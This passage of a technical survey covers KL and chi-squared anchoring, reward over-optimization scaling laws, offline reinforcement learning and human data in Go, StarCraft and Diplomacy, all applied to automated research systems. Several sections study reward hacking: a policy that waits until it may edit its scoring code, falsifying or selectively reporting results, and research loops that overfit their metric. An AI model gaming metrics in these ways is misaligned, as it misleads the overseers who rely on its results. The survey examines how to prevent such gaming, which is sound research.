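The guarantees so far concern distance from the reference policy, which is only an imitation of the experts. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can be close to the imitation and very far from the people it imitates. Imitation training heavily penalizes a model for missing things experts do, but only lightly for adding things they never do. If experts never falsify a result and the imitation does so 0.5% of the time, a policy identical to the imitation has a KL divergence of zero from the imitation and infinity from the experts.

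Cohen and colleagues argue that the problem is worst in situations the experts never faced:

1. A careful Bayesian imitator keeps some probability on every explanation of the experts' behaviour that fits the record.
2. One such explanation is that experts behave as recorded until some new event occurs, and then do whatever maximizes the reward. The record can't contradict this, because the event has never happened.
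3. The imitator favours explanations with short descriptions. If the event and the reward are simple, this one is only slightly longer than the honest explanation. Each extra bit of description costs the policy about 0.7 nats.
4. A trained policy can therefore wait for a simple new event and then maximize the reward at a modest total KL cost. That cost doesn't grow with the time the policy goes on doing so.

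More expert data helps only by making new events rarer and more complicated, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. For a research system, a new event might be the first time it has permission to edit the scoring code.

The theorem assumes an idealized predictor that nobody can build, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a real language model, Mixtral. They trained a policy to play a teacher and rewarded it for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. They designed an architecture that kept the KL divergence for a whole conversation within 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies received a neutral reward of 0.5. The policy used much of the allowed divergence to start the silence, and continuing it added almost no more.

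With 10 nats, the policy did the same less reliably. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's conversations to the 10-nat policy's in about 85% of comparisons. The behaviour did not weaken in longer conversations, even though the average KL divergence per word was lower. A per-step limit on KL divergence is therefore a poor guide to safety in a long research project.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the experts assigns to it. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system requests help from a human. If the true model of the experts is among the plausible ones, any policy within a given KL distance of this imitator is within the same distance of the experts. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator at a practical scale. It might also request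 help very often in research, because most good projects contain something new.

### Chi-squared penalties

KL divergence lightly penalizes choices that are rare under the reference policy, because it uses the logarithm of the ratio of current to reference probability. Each tenfold increase in a choice's probability adds only 2.3 to its log ratio. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself over the current policy's choices, then subtracts 1. If the current policy takes an option 1% of the time and the reference policy takes it one time in a million, that option contributes about 0.09 nats to the KL divergence and 100 to the chi-squared divergence.

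*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses a penalty equal to β times the sum of the KL divergence and half the chi-squared divergence. For rewards between 0 and R, the KL penalty alone lets an option's probability grow by a factor of up to about exp(R/β), while the combined penalty limits the factor to about 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the two limits are about 22,000 and 11.

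In the four-option example, the combined penalty gives C 67% and D 0.02% at β = 0.01, and C 99.9% and D 0.1% at β = 0.001. With KL alone, C never gets more than about 66% at any β. The combined penalty separates C from D because experts choose C 10,000 times as often as D. If experts overlooked C as completely as they avoid D, the combined penalty would exclude both.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, connect the penalty to the quality of the metric. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r across the starting policy's behaviour. With gains measured in standard deviations, they prove that

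true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared)] / r

With r = 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 4, a proxy gain of 2 guarantees a true gain of at least 1. If the divergence is 16, the same proxy gain does not guarantee any improvement.

The divergence in this formula compares how often the two policies reach each situation and act in it, whereas the usual KL penalty compares only their choices within each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues found that this difference matters a great deal. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of treatment:

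| Training | True score |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | −72,600 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −599,000 |
| KL penalty on choices | −73,400 |
| Chi-squared penalty on choices | −74,800 |
| KL penalty on situations and choices | −48,900 |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations and choices | −47,600 |
| True reward | −43,400 |

Most of the improvement came from including situations, and switching from KL to chi-squared added little. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, including situations makes no difference, and chi-squared raised the score from 16.37 to 16.94, only slightly above the 16.81 reached with KL. These scores use the strength of each penalty that gave the highest true reward, which a real lab can't see. Chi-squared penalties tended to work over a wider range of strengths, as they do in the four-option example.

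A system that makes hundreds of small edits to research code is more like the insulin controller than the chatbot. Each edit can look normal while the code drifts into a state that no expert would have produced.

### Measuring over-optimization

The rise and fall of true reward in the four-option example also occurs in language models, where Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard for true reward. They had it choose the better answer in 100,000 pairs and trained smaller proxy models on those choices. Then they optimized a language model against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

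With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, and constants a and b that differ between methods and proxies, these curves fitted the gold scores:

- best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b × ln d)

Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods with no separate reward model.

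Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Adding one raised the policy's proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise its gold score. The penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They caution that this finding may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, a KL anchor protects a lab only when the lab knows how strong to make it, which requires a measurement that the system isn't trained on.

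Aouad and colleagues later examined how far a policy can usefully move for a given amount of data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain in gold score grew roughly as the square root of the smaller of the KL divergence and ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. This formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. Ignoring constants, it doubles from about 7 to 14 nats as the number of comparisons goes from 1,000 to 1 million. Always choosing an option that experts choose with probability p uses ln(1/p) nats of this budget, so M comparisons support choosing options that experts choose about once in M times.

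If research results behave like these comparisons, 300 experiments would justify letting the policy move about 5.7 nats from the anchor. At that distance, the KL bound still allows a kind of gaming with a one-in-a-million chance under the anchor to occur nearly half the time. A lab could refresh its reward model with new experiments as the policy moves, but the anchor alone would leave a large gap in protection against gaming.

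### Research loops that narrow toward the metric

In *Beneath the Diff*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for gaming in automated research. In their system, a language model (Claude Opus 4.7 in the main runs) edits the code of a machine-learning experiment. The system runs the new code for up to five minutes and keeps the edit if the metric improves. They ran this loop on four tasks: training a small language model, teaching a model to follow instructions, improving a model's mathematics, and optimizing prompts. Every ten steps, they also scored the best version so far on independent tests of related abilities.

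After 300 steps, only 38% to 49% of the measured improvement carried over to the independent tests. Some loss is normal, because those tests cover somewhat different abilities. As a control, He and colleagues drew edits at random from a pool that the language model had written at the start, and 74% to 81% of the measured improvement from those edits carried over.

On the small language model, the full loop reduced the error by 0.142 nats per token, of which about 0.058 carried over to the independent tests. Random edits reduced it by only 0.073, but about 0.057 carried over. On the independent tests, adaptive search did almost no better than random edits on this task, and it had only a modest lead on the other three.

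The edits also became more alike. Over 500 steps, the number of distinct kinds of edit fell by 50% to 70%, although the changed lines of code looked as varied as before. By step 200 on the small language model, 74% of accepted edits adjusted the learning-rate schedule or the settings of the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the model's weights. A typical edit lengthened the warm-up period, during which the learning rate rises, from 200 steps to 220.

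Any expert might make that edit, so an anchor to expert choices would hardly penalize it. He and colleagues did not test an anchor, but their explanation of the narrowing implies that an anchor could make it worse. They argue that the language model already tends to propose common kinds of edit, and that small adjustments pass the acceptance test more reliably than bold changes. The model then receives its past successes as input and proposes similar edits. On the instruction-following task, descriptions of its edits became more similar to published abstracts as the run went on.

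Raising the randomness of the model's output barely helped. A method that favours neglected kinds of edit and rejects near-copies of recent ones worked better. It also returns to an earlier version when the measured gain exceeds the gain on independent tests by too much. The share of improvement that carried over to a further set of tests, which the loop never used, rose from 41% to 74%. It reached 67% with the first two measures alone and 62% with only the return to earlier versions.

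The experiments used small models and short runs, mostly with three repeats per setting. Even so, pushing the system away from its usual choices reduced gaming, the opposite of what the argument for an anchor predicts.

### Gaming that experts practise

An anchor protects least when experts game the metric themselves. Suppose experts run each experiment with five random seeds and, in 30% of cases, report only the best result. If scores are normally distributed, the best of five is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the true mean, so this practice raises the measured reward without any progress.

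If experts report selectively 30% of the time, a policy that always did so would have a KL divergence from them of only ln(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats, and a chi-squared divergence of 2.3. A 10% quantilizer could also report selectively every time. The pessimistic imitator would not prevent this either, because it excludes only what experts never do.

Imitation followed by reinforcement learning would make selective reporting more common. Imitation teaches the system to report selectively 30% of the time, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for doing so. With β equal to half a standard deviation of the noise, the best policy would report selectively about 81% of the time.

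The lab has to correct this in the reward or in the training data. It can fix the number of seeds in advance and reward the average of all the runs. It can also favor imitating experts who ignore improvements smaller than the noise, as the strongest experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's study did. Rewarding expert approval of a plan before anyone runs it would remove the incentive to inflate the result, but experts who report selectively might also approve plans that allow selective reporting.

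## Learning from logged research records without new experiments

A laboratory that can't run new experiments may have an archive of old ones. Each entry records what the team knew at the time, what it did next and the measured gain. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on these records alone. Unlike imitation, it uses the results, so the policy can learn to favor choices that researchers made rarely but successfully. Keeping the policy close to the researchers' recorded choices matters more here than in ordinary reinforcement learning, because no new experiment will expose its mistakes.

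### Why ordinary reinforcement learning fails on a fixed log

Most offline methods learn a value function, Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward that follows choice a in situation s. Q-learning, a standard method, moves each estimate towards a target:

target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the recorded result, s′ is the situation that came next, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. The maximum covers every possible next choice a′, including choices that nobody in the log made. A neural network estimates values for those choices too, but the log has no results to correct those estimates.

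Taking the maximum then turns random error into overestimation. Suppose 1,000 untried proposals all have a true gain of zero, and the network's estimates have a typical error of 1. The highest estimate will be about 3.2 on average, and the policy will choose that proposal. The overestimate also enters the targets for every step that leads to that proposal.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) call this extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. In one of their tests, two agents learned from identical data with the same algorithm, but only one of them controlled the simulated robot that produced the data. The other agent did much worse in every trial. In another test, an agent learning from a trained expert's data soon drifted to actions unlike the expert's, overrated them and failed. An agent that can act will try an option it overrates and correct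 its estimate from the result, but an agent learning only from a fixed log can't run that test, so the error stays.

### How much caution to apply

The simplest remedy is to mark down options with few records. Take an archive of 100 projects in three directions, where the results within each direction have a standard deviation of 1. Score each direction by

average gain − c/√(number of projects)

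where c sets the degree of caution.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 90 | 9 | 1 |
| Average gain | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Score at c = 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.13 | **1.50** |
| Score at c = 1.1 | 0.88 | **0.93** | 0.90 |
| Score at c = 2 | **0.79** | 0.63 | 0.00 |

Direction C has the highest score when c is below 1.05, B when c is between 1.05 and about 1.32, and A when c is higher. If the noise follows a normal distribution, these scores are lower limits on the true averages. A lab that wants 80% confidence in each limit would choose C, one that wants 90% would choose B, and one that wants 95% would choose A. Whether the lab follows the outlier therefore depends only on how cautious it is. If two more projects in direction C also averaged 2.0, C would have the highest score even at c = 2, but an offline learner can't run them.

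Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) analyse scores of this kind in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*. Without a penalty, a poor option can get the highest score through one lucky result. A larger log does not necessarily prevent this. They show that for every log size of 500 records or more, there is a problem in which choosing the option with the highest unpenalised score does badly, even though over 90% of the records contain the best option.

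With a very large penalty, the rule picks the most common choice, so it imitates the experts. If experts choose the best option more than half the time, the chance of error falls exponentially as records accumulate, but if they choose it less than half the time, imitation can fail completely. A moderate penalty still works in that case, with a shortfall of roughly 1/√(pN), where p is the share of the N records that contain the best option. For a blind spot with p = 1%, reducing the shortfall to 0.1 takes about 10,000 records, ignoring constants and logarithms.

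Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that when the same decision recurs, no single penalty setting is best in both cases. With two or more kinds of situation, a moderate penalty achieves close to the best possible rate in both cases. But these rates describe large logs, and they aren't enough to decide among 100 projects.

### Methods that stay close to the log

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which Fujimoto, Meger and Precup introduced, restricts the policy to choices like those in the log. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, give a version for choices from a list:

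1. Train an imitation model to estimate how often the log contains each choice in a given situation.
2. Divide each probability by that of the most common choice, and drop every option whose ratio is not above a threshold τ.
3. Choose the remaining option with the highest Q. Apply the same restriction to the maximum in the Q-learning target.

In the example, the ratios are 1 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.011 for C. The policy can choose C with a threshold of 0.01, chooses B with 0.05, and can choose only A with 0.3. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues tested BCQ on Atari games, using 10 million recorded steps from one partly trained agent. Many rival methods did worse than the agent that produced the log. BCQ did as well as or better than that agent did when its random exploratory moves were removed, and the researchers compare BCQ to a robust form of imitation.

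Instead of forbidding rare choices, a developer can penalize them. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set out a general framework, BRAC, in which the policy maximizes

average Q − α × (distance from the logged policy)

If the distance is KL divergence and the project has only one decision, this is the anchored objective, with the logged policy as the reference and α as β. In longer projects, the developer can also subtract the penalty from the value of later steps, so that the policy avoids situations where it would have to depart from the log. In Wu and colleagues' tests on simulated robots, a fixed α did slightly better than one adjusted automatically during training. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that Wu and colleagues also tried KL divergence and two other distance measures, and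 that none had a consistent advantage. However, they chose the penalty strength by running the trained policies in the simulator, which a lab with only an archive cannot do.

For numerical choices, such as a learning rate, Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add one imitation term to an existing algorithm called TD3. Their method, TD3+BC, maximizes

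λ × Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where π(s) is the policy's choice, a is the logged choice, and a larger λ means a weaker anchor. It matched the best methods of its time and took less than half as long to run. Fujimoto and Gu also found that every offline method they tested, including their own, gave unstable policies. Performance varied widely between attempts by the same policy and between nearby stopping points in training. A lab that can afford only one trial of its trained policy may therefore get a bad result from a method that works well on average.

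A third approach changes the value estimates. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, minimizes

α × (average Q under the policy − average Q under the log) + ½ × (average squared error on the targets)

The first part lowers the values of choices that the policy favours more than the log does, and raises the values of logged choices. The second part keeps the estimates close to the recorded results. For a single decision, the solution is

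Q(x) = measured average − α × (policy probability of x / logged probability of x − 1)

A policy that always chooses C, which makes up 1% of the log, has an estimated value of 2.0 − 99α. At α = 0.005 this is about 1.5, the highest estimate. At α = 0.01 it falls to about 1.0, and always choosing B has the highest estimate, 1.2. At α = 0.05 it falls to about −3, and always choosing A has the highest estimate.

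Averaged over the policy's choices, the deduction is α times the chi-squared divergence from the log, so CQL penalizes choices that are rare in the log much more heavily than a KL penalty would. Kumar and colleagues show that a smaller α is enough to avoid overestimating a policy's value as the log grows, which agrees with the PAC-Bayes argument for weakening the anchor. On many benchmark tasks, CQL earned up to two to five times as much reward as earlier methods.

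Conservative value estimation can also be too pessimistic. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) reduces this pessimism by using several consecutive recorded results in each target, which keeps the estimates closer to the true value of the logged policy.

### Weighted imitation and the anchored optimum

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) comes closest to the anchored policy described earlier. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, derive it as follows:

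1. Define a choice's advantage as the reward that followed it minus the average reward in that situation.
2. Look for the policy with the highest expected advantage within a fixed KL distance of the logged policy.
3. Let β be the price per nat that enforces this limit. The best policy is then the logged probability × exp(advantage/β), rescaled to sum to 1.
4. Train a network to imitate the logged choices, giving each one a weight of exp(advantage/β).

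The formula in step 3 is the anchored optimum, with the log in place of the expert model. Subtracting the situation's average doesn't change the best policy. The last step uses only supervised learning to approximate the optimum, so the network doesn't have to estimate the value of an unlogged choice.

Using the average gains in the example, the formula gives C 6.5% at β = 0.5 and 53% at β = 0.2. It doesn't account for C having only one project. AWR also weights individual results, so it favours lucky ones. At β = 0.5, if the noise is normally distributed, a direction whose results have a standard deviation of 1 gets on average about 7.4 times the weight of an equally good direction with no noise.

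Implicit Q-learning (IQL), from Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, averages over chance outcomes before it applies the weights:

1. Estimate the value V(s) of each situation as an upper expectile of Q over the logged choices. An expectile is an average that counts values above it and below it unequally. If half the choices have a Q of 0 and half have a Q of 1, the 0.9 expectile is 0.9.
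2. Move each Q(s, a) towards r + γV(s′), which involves no unlogged choice.
3. Imitate the logged choices with weights of exp((Q − V)/β). Kostrikov and colleagues write β for the inverse of this quantity, so in their notation a larger β means a weaker anchor.

Repeating the first two steps lets the method combine good parts of different projects. If one team prepared its data well but trained its model badly, and another did the reverse, IQL can learn to combine the first team's data preparation with the second team's training. Imitating only the most successful projects would miss both. But with only one project in direction C, there are no other results to average, so the estimate is still noisy.

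### When offline learning beats imitation

If the logged experts always chose perfectly and new projects resemble the old ones, no method has a better worst-case guarantee than imitation. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) prove this in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* and then look for conditions that favour offline reinforcement learning. Offline reinforcement learning can do better when new projects start from different situations, or when only a few steps are critical, meaning that few of the available choices lead to a good outcome. At the other steps, many choices work about equally well. Offline reinforcement learning can learn this from the logged results, while an imitator still tries to copy the expert's exact choice.

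In theory, offline learning has a larger advantage over imitation when the log includes experts' mistakes and also covers the situations the best policy would meet. The upper bound on offline learning's shortfall then grows with the square root of a project's length, while the bound for imitation grows in proportion to the length, even with the same number of flawless records.

Kumar and colleagues compared imitation with CQL on simulated robot-arm tasks. The experts were scripts, and the noisy logs included failed attempts. The table shows success rates.

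| Task | Imitation, expert log | CQL, expert log, untuned | CQL, expert log, tuned | CQL, noisy log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

They tuned CQL without new trials by checking its value estimates for signs of overfitting or underfitting. Most of the improvement came from the failures in the log. With human demonstrations of four tasks for a simulated hand, tuned CQL had no clear lead over imitation. It scored 78% at hammering, compared with 71% for imitation, but 79% at opening a door, compared with 86%. Both methods scored zero at moving an object. A lab whose archive contains only successful human projects would probably get results closer to these than to those in the last column of the table.

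### Language models trained on old data

Language models have an advantage here because they have already learned from human writing. *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026) describes using human submissions with stored test results to train code-writing models without running any programs during training. It suggests that human-written code may be close enough to a language model's own output to reduce the mismatch between the logged data and the policy. That seems plausible for ordinary research proposals too, but less so for unusual ones.

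Most related work reuses data from earlier versions of the same model, so the mismatch is smaller than it would be with a human archive. Even then, *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) finds that GRPO tolerates only a limited mismatch. Training on older data can become unstable, and *BAPO* (2025) reduces the instability by adjusting the clipping limits during training. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports a simple method that equals or beats GRPO on competition mathematics and coding with fewer samples, but leaves human data to future work. *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) comes closer to using a research archive by training on 1,500 ideas that already had measured results.

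### What research archives leave out

All these methods assume that the log records the results of people's choices and describes everything in each situation that was relevant to those choices. Research archives often meet neither assumption.

An idea that nobody funded has no recorded result, so a cautious method will avoid it even if it is good. Any blind spot that all past funders shared will therefore remain. Funders may also have demanded stronger evidence for unpopular ideas than for popular ones. The few unpopular projects in the archive would then be unusually good examples, and their average result would overstate what unpopular ideas normally yield.

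Missing failures cause a bias that more data can't remove. Suppose researchers record only projects with a positive gain, and gains are normally distributed. If the standard deviation is 1, a direction with a true average gain of 1.0 will show an average of about 1.3 in the records, and a direction with a true average of zero will show about 0.8. If the standard deviation of the second direction is 2 instead, it will show about 1.6 and look better than the first. Penalties based on the number of records don't help, since they shrink as the misleading records accumulate. The code histories that Gong and colleagues collected include some failures, as 11.5% of decisions were later abandoned, but every project had ended in a paper at a leading machine-learning conference.

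Results also arrive late. If projects in one direction take three months and those in another take three years, a recent archive will contain mostly the quick ones. If teams stop bad projects early, the slow direction will at first look worse than it is, because its failures enter the archive before its successes. Waiting for complete results is also a problem, because by then better tools may have changed which choices are good.

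Hidden reasons are harder to detect. Suppose a researcher chooses direction C only after an unrecorded informal test looks promising, which happens in 1% of projects. C gains 2.0 after a promising test and nothing otherwise. C therefore averages 2.0 in the archive, but a policy that always chose C would average 0.02, against 1.0 for A. A policy that imitated the archive without seeing the tests would choose C 1% of the time and lose about 0.01 per project compared with always choosing A.

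In this case a strong anchor prevents a serious mistake. If C were a real blind spot, the archive could look the same, and a strong anchor would miss the opportunity. Randomly assigning a few projects to C would distinguish the two cases, but that would require new experiments.

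## Experiments in games: Go, StarCraft and Diplomacy

In a game, a program can test an unpopular move by playing it thousands of times, and the rules determine the exact result. Researchers can therefore train one system with human data and another without, and see which plays better. In Go, a system trained without any human games became the strongest player. In StarCraft, training without human data failed badly. In seven-player Diplomacy, a system trained without human data did well among copies of itself but poorly among agents trained on human play.

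### AlphaGo: human moves as a guide to search

Go is a two-player board game with about 250 legal moves in a typical position and about 150 moves in a game. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional at the full game without a handicap. Two of its training stages matter here:

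1. **Imitation.** A network learned to predict the moves in about 28 million positions from games between strong amateurs. It predicted 57.0% of the moves in positions it had not seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system.
2. **Reinforcement learning.** A copy of that network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Training made its moves more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. After one day and 1.28 million games, it won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network.

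The second stage had no penalty for moving away from the imitation network, so human play provided a starting point but no anchor.

When AlphaGo plays a match, it doesn't simply choose a network's favourite move. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations. At each step of a simulation, the search follows the move with the highest total of

estimated value + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

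Here P is the move's prior probability according to a policy network, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and n is the number of those that tried this move. AlphaGo used c = 5, so an untried move with a prior of 0.1% gets a bonus of 0.05 after 100 simulations and 0.5 after 10,000. Values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. With enough simulations, the search therefore examines even moves that the network would hardly ever choose.

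The prior's influence on the search weakens as evidence arrives. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) explains that this kind of search approximately maximizes value with a KL penalty for distance from the prior. The bonus formula implies a weight of about c/√N on the penalty, so the weight halves when the number of simulations quadruples. PAC-Bayes theory gives the same rate for lowering β as experiments accumulate. However, the KL divergence here runs in the opposite direction from the usual one, so it mainly penalizes neglecting moves that the prior favours.

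Silver and colleagues tried both networks as the source of P. AlphaGo was stronger with the imitation network, even though that network lost most of its games against the reinforcement-trained one. They presume this is because people choose "a diverse beam of promising moves", while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best move. A search works by comparing alternatives, so it gains little from a prior that puts nearly all its weight on one move.

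The value function used to judge positions worked better in the search when it was derived from the reinforcement-trained network's play than from the imitation network's play.

A research system could divide the work the same way. A model of expert choices would propose a range of experiments, and a model trained on results would rank them. But since AlphaGo's reinforcement stage had no anchor, an anchored version might have kept enough variety to do both jobs.

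### Expert iteration and AlphaGo Zero

A tree search usually finds better moves than the network that guides it, so its choices can serve as training data for that network. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, built an algorithm on this idea and called it expert iteration. They tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. The "expert" is a tree search, not a person, and the "apprentice" is a neural network:

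1. The apprentice plays against itself, and the algorithm samples positions from those games.
2. In each position, the expert searches ahead, using the apprentice's probabilities as a guide, and produces a stronger choice.
3. The apprentice trains to imitate the expert's choices.
4. The new apprentice guides the next round of search, and the loop repeats.

A good apprentice greatly improves the search. In Hex, search guided by a trained apprentice won 97% of games against the same search without one. Doubling the simulations in the unguided search gave it a win rate of only 56%. The final system, which started with no human games, beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion program. Developers have since adapted the loop to language models.

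Anthony and colleagues also compared training a network on only the move that the expert search selected with training it on the share of simulations that each move received. The two networks predicted the selected move about equally well, with errors of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the one trained on shares was about 50 Elo points stronger, which corresponds to winning about 57% of games against the other. The shares show when two moves were nearly equal, so training penalizes the network less for confusing them. This result supports recording how sure experts were, as well as what they chose.

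*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, applies the same loop to Go in AlphaGo Zero, which starts from random play. A single network gives both move probabilities and an estimate of who will win. The program runs 1,600 simulations to choose each move, then trains the network so that its probabilities match the share of simulations each move received and its estimate matches the game's winner. Each round's network becomes the prior for the next, so training doesn't keep the program close to its initial policy.

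A loop like this could keep missing a good move that the network rates near zero. To prevent this, AlphaGo Zero replaces a quarter of the prior in the current position with random noise. On an empty board, a move that the network rates at zero then gets an average prior of about 0.07%.

After training for three days over 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. At about 150 moves a game, this training took roughly a trillion simulations.

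Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same design to predict moves from human games. They then tested the networks on professional games that neither kind of training had used:

| | Human games | Self-play, 3 days | Self-play, 40 days, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted | 54.3% | 49.0% | 51.3% |
| Error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 | 0.180 |

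The network trained on human games was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-play program was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. The self-play program also predicted the winners of professional games more accurately according to the paper's figures, although the text states the opposite. The difference in accuracy is weak evidence, because training on human games gave very little weight to predicting the winner.

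This experiment compares imitation alone with reinforcement learning alone. The closest test of the combined recipe is AlphaGo Master, which used the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human moves. It reached a rating of 4,858, compared with 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, and lost a match against AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master also used handcrafted features and a different way of evaluating positions, so the human starting point may not explain its weaker results. It had already beaten leading professionals 60–0 in online games. Starting from human play therefore did not prevent it from going far beyond human play, though it may have limited further improvement.

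AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals use, but later played previously unknown variations more often. People had missed these variations despite playing Go for thousands of years with an exact result for every game. Experts in a young research field with noisy results probably miss more.

### AlphaStar: a permanent penalty for leaving human play

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time while seeing only part of the map. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) puts the number of possible actions at about 10²⁶ per step, and a game lasts thousands of steps.

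To show why trial and error struggles here, they give the example of a program that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it builds aircraft and uses them clumsily, it will lose more often, so training will discourage it from building them. It would discover that aircraft are useful only if it built them and used them well in the same game, which is very unlikely to happen through random variation.

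Their program, AlphaStar, used human data in three ways:

- **Starting point:** it first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%.
- **Anchor:** throughout reinforcement learning, a KL penalty discouraged it from moving away from the imitation policy.
- **Human strategies:** in some games, it received extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game, such as the order of the first 20 units and buildings.

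Vinyals and colleagues measured what these added in a simplified setting, with one map, one match-up and 10 billion training steps:

| Human data used | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and human strategies | 1,540 |

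A program that never acts is rated zero on this scale. With no human data, the system did worse than the game's "very easy" built-in opponent, which is rated 418.

Without the KL penalty, reinforcement learning from the human starting point gained only 84 points over imitation, equivalent to winning about 62% of games. Adding the penalty gained another 380 points, equivalent to winning about 90% of games against the version without it. Vinyals and colleagues explain that their use of human data keeps a wide variety of strategies in use throughout training. In AlphaGo, by contrast, reinforcement learning without a penalty improved greatly on imitation.

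This is strong evidence for having an anchor in a game like StarCraft, but weak evidence about how strong the anchor should be. The experiment compared a penalty with no penalty, whereas experiments with language models have varied β. The StarCraft experiment also doesn't show whether removing the penalty late in training would help, or whether the system without human data would have recovered with far more training.

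The full AlphaStar system trained for 44 days. The imitation policy alone ranked above 84% of human players, and the final version ranked above 99.8%. AlphaStar therefore improved well beyond the average play it imitated despite its permanent anchor, though the anchor might still have limited it at the highest level of play.

AlphaStar also used the imitation policy to search for new strategies. Some agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole population. Vinyals and colleagues periodically reset many of these exploiters to the imitation policy, which encouraged them to develop in different directions. A research lab could similarly restart from its expert-derived model several times and pool the discoveries. But anchoring agents to the imitation policy can preserve a less common strategy, such as using aircraft, only if it appears in human games.

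### Diplomacy: when success depends on other people

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. All players give orders to their units at the same time. The "no-press" version forbids communication, but players can still cooperate, for example by ordering a unit to support another player's attack. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders in one turn.

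In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained an early system, DipNet, to imitate more than 150,000 human games, then improved it with reinforcement learning through self-play. DipNet beat popular rule-based programs both before and after this second stage. But Jacob and colleagues report that the reinforcement learning caused cooperation to break down, so starting from human games was not enough to preserve cooperation.

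Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained their system, DORA, without human data in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*. DORA proposes a short list of actions for each player and looks for an equilibrium, in which no player would gain by changing its choice alone. It then trains its network to propose the equilibrium actions.

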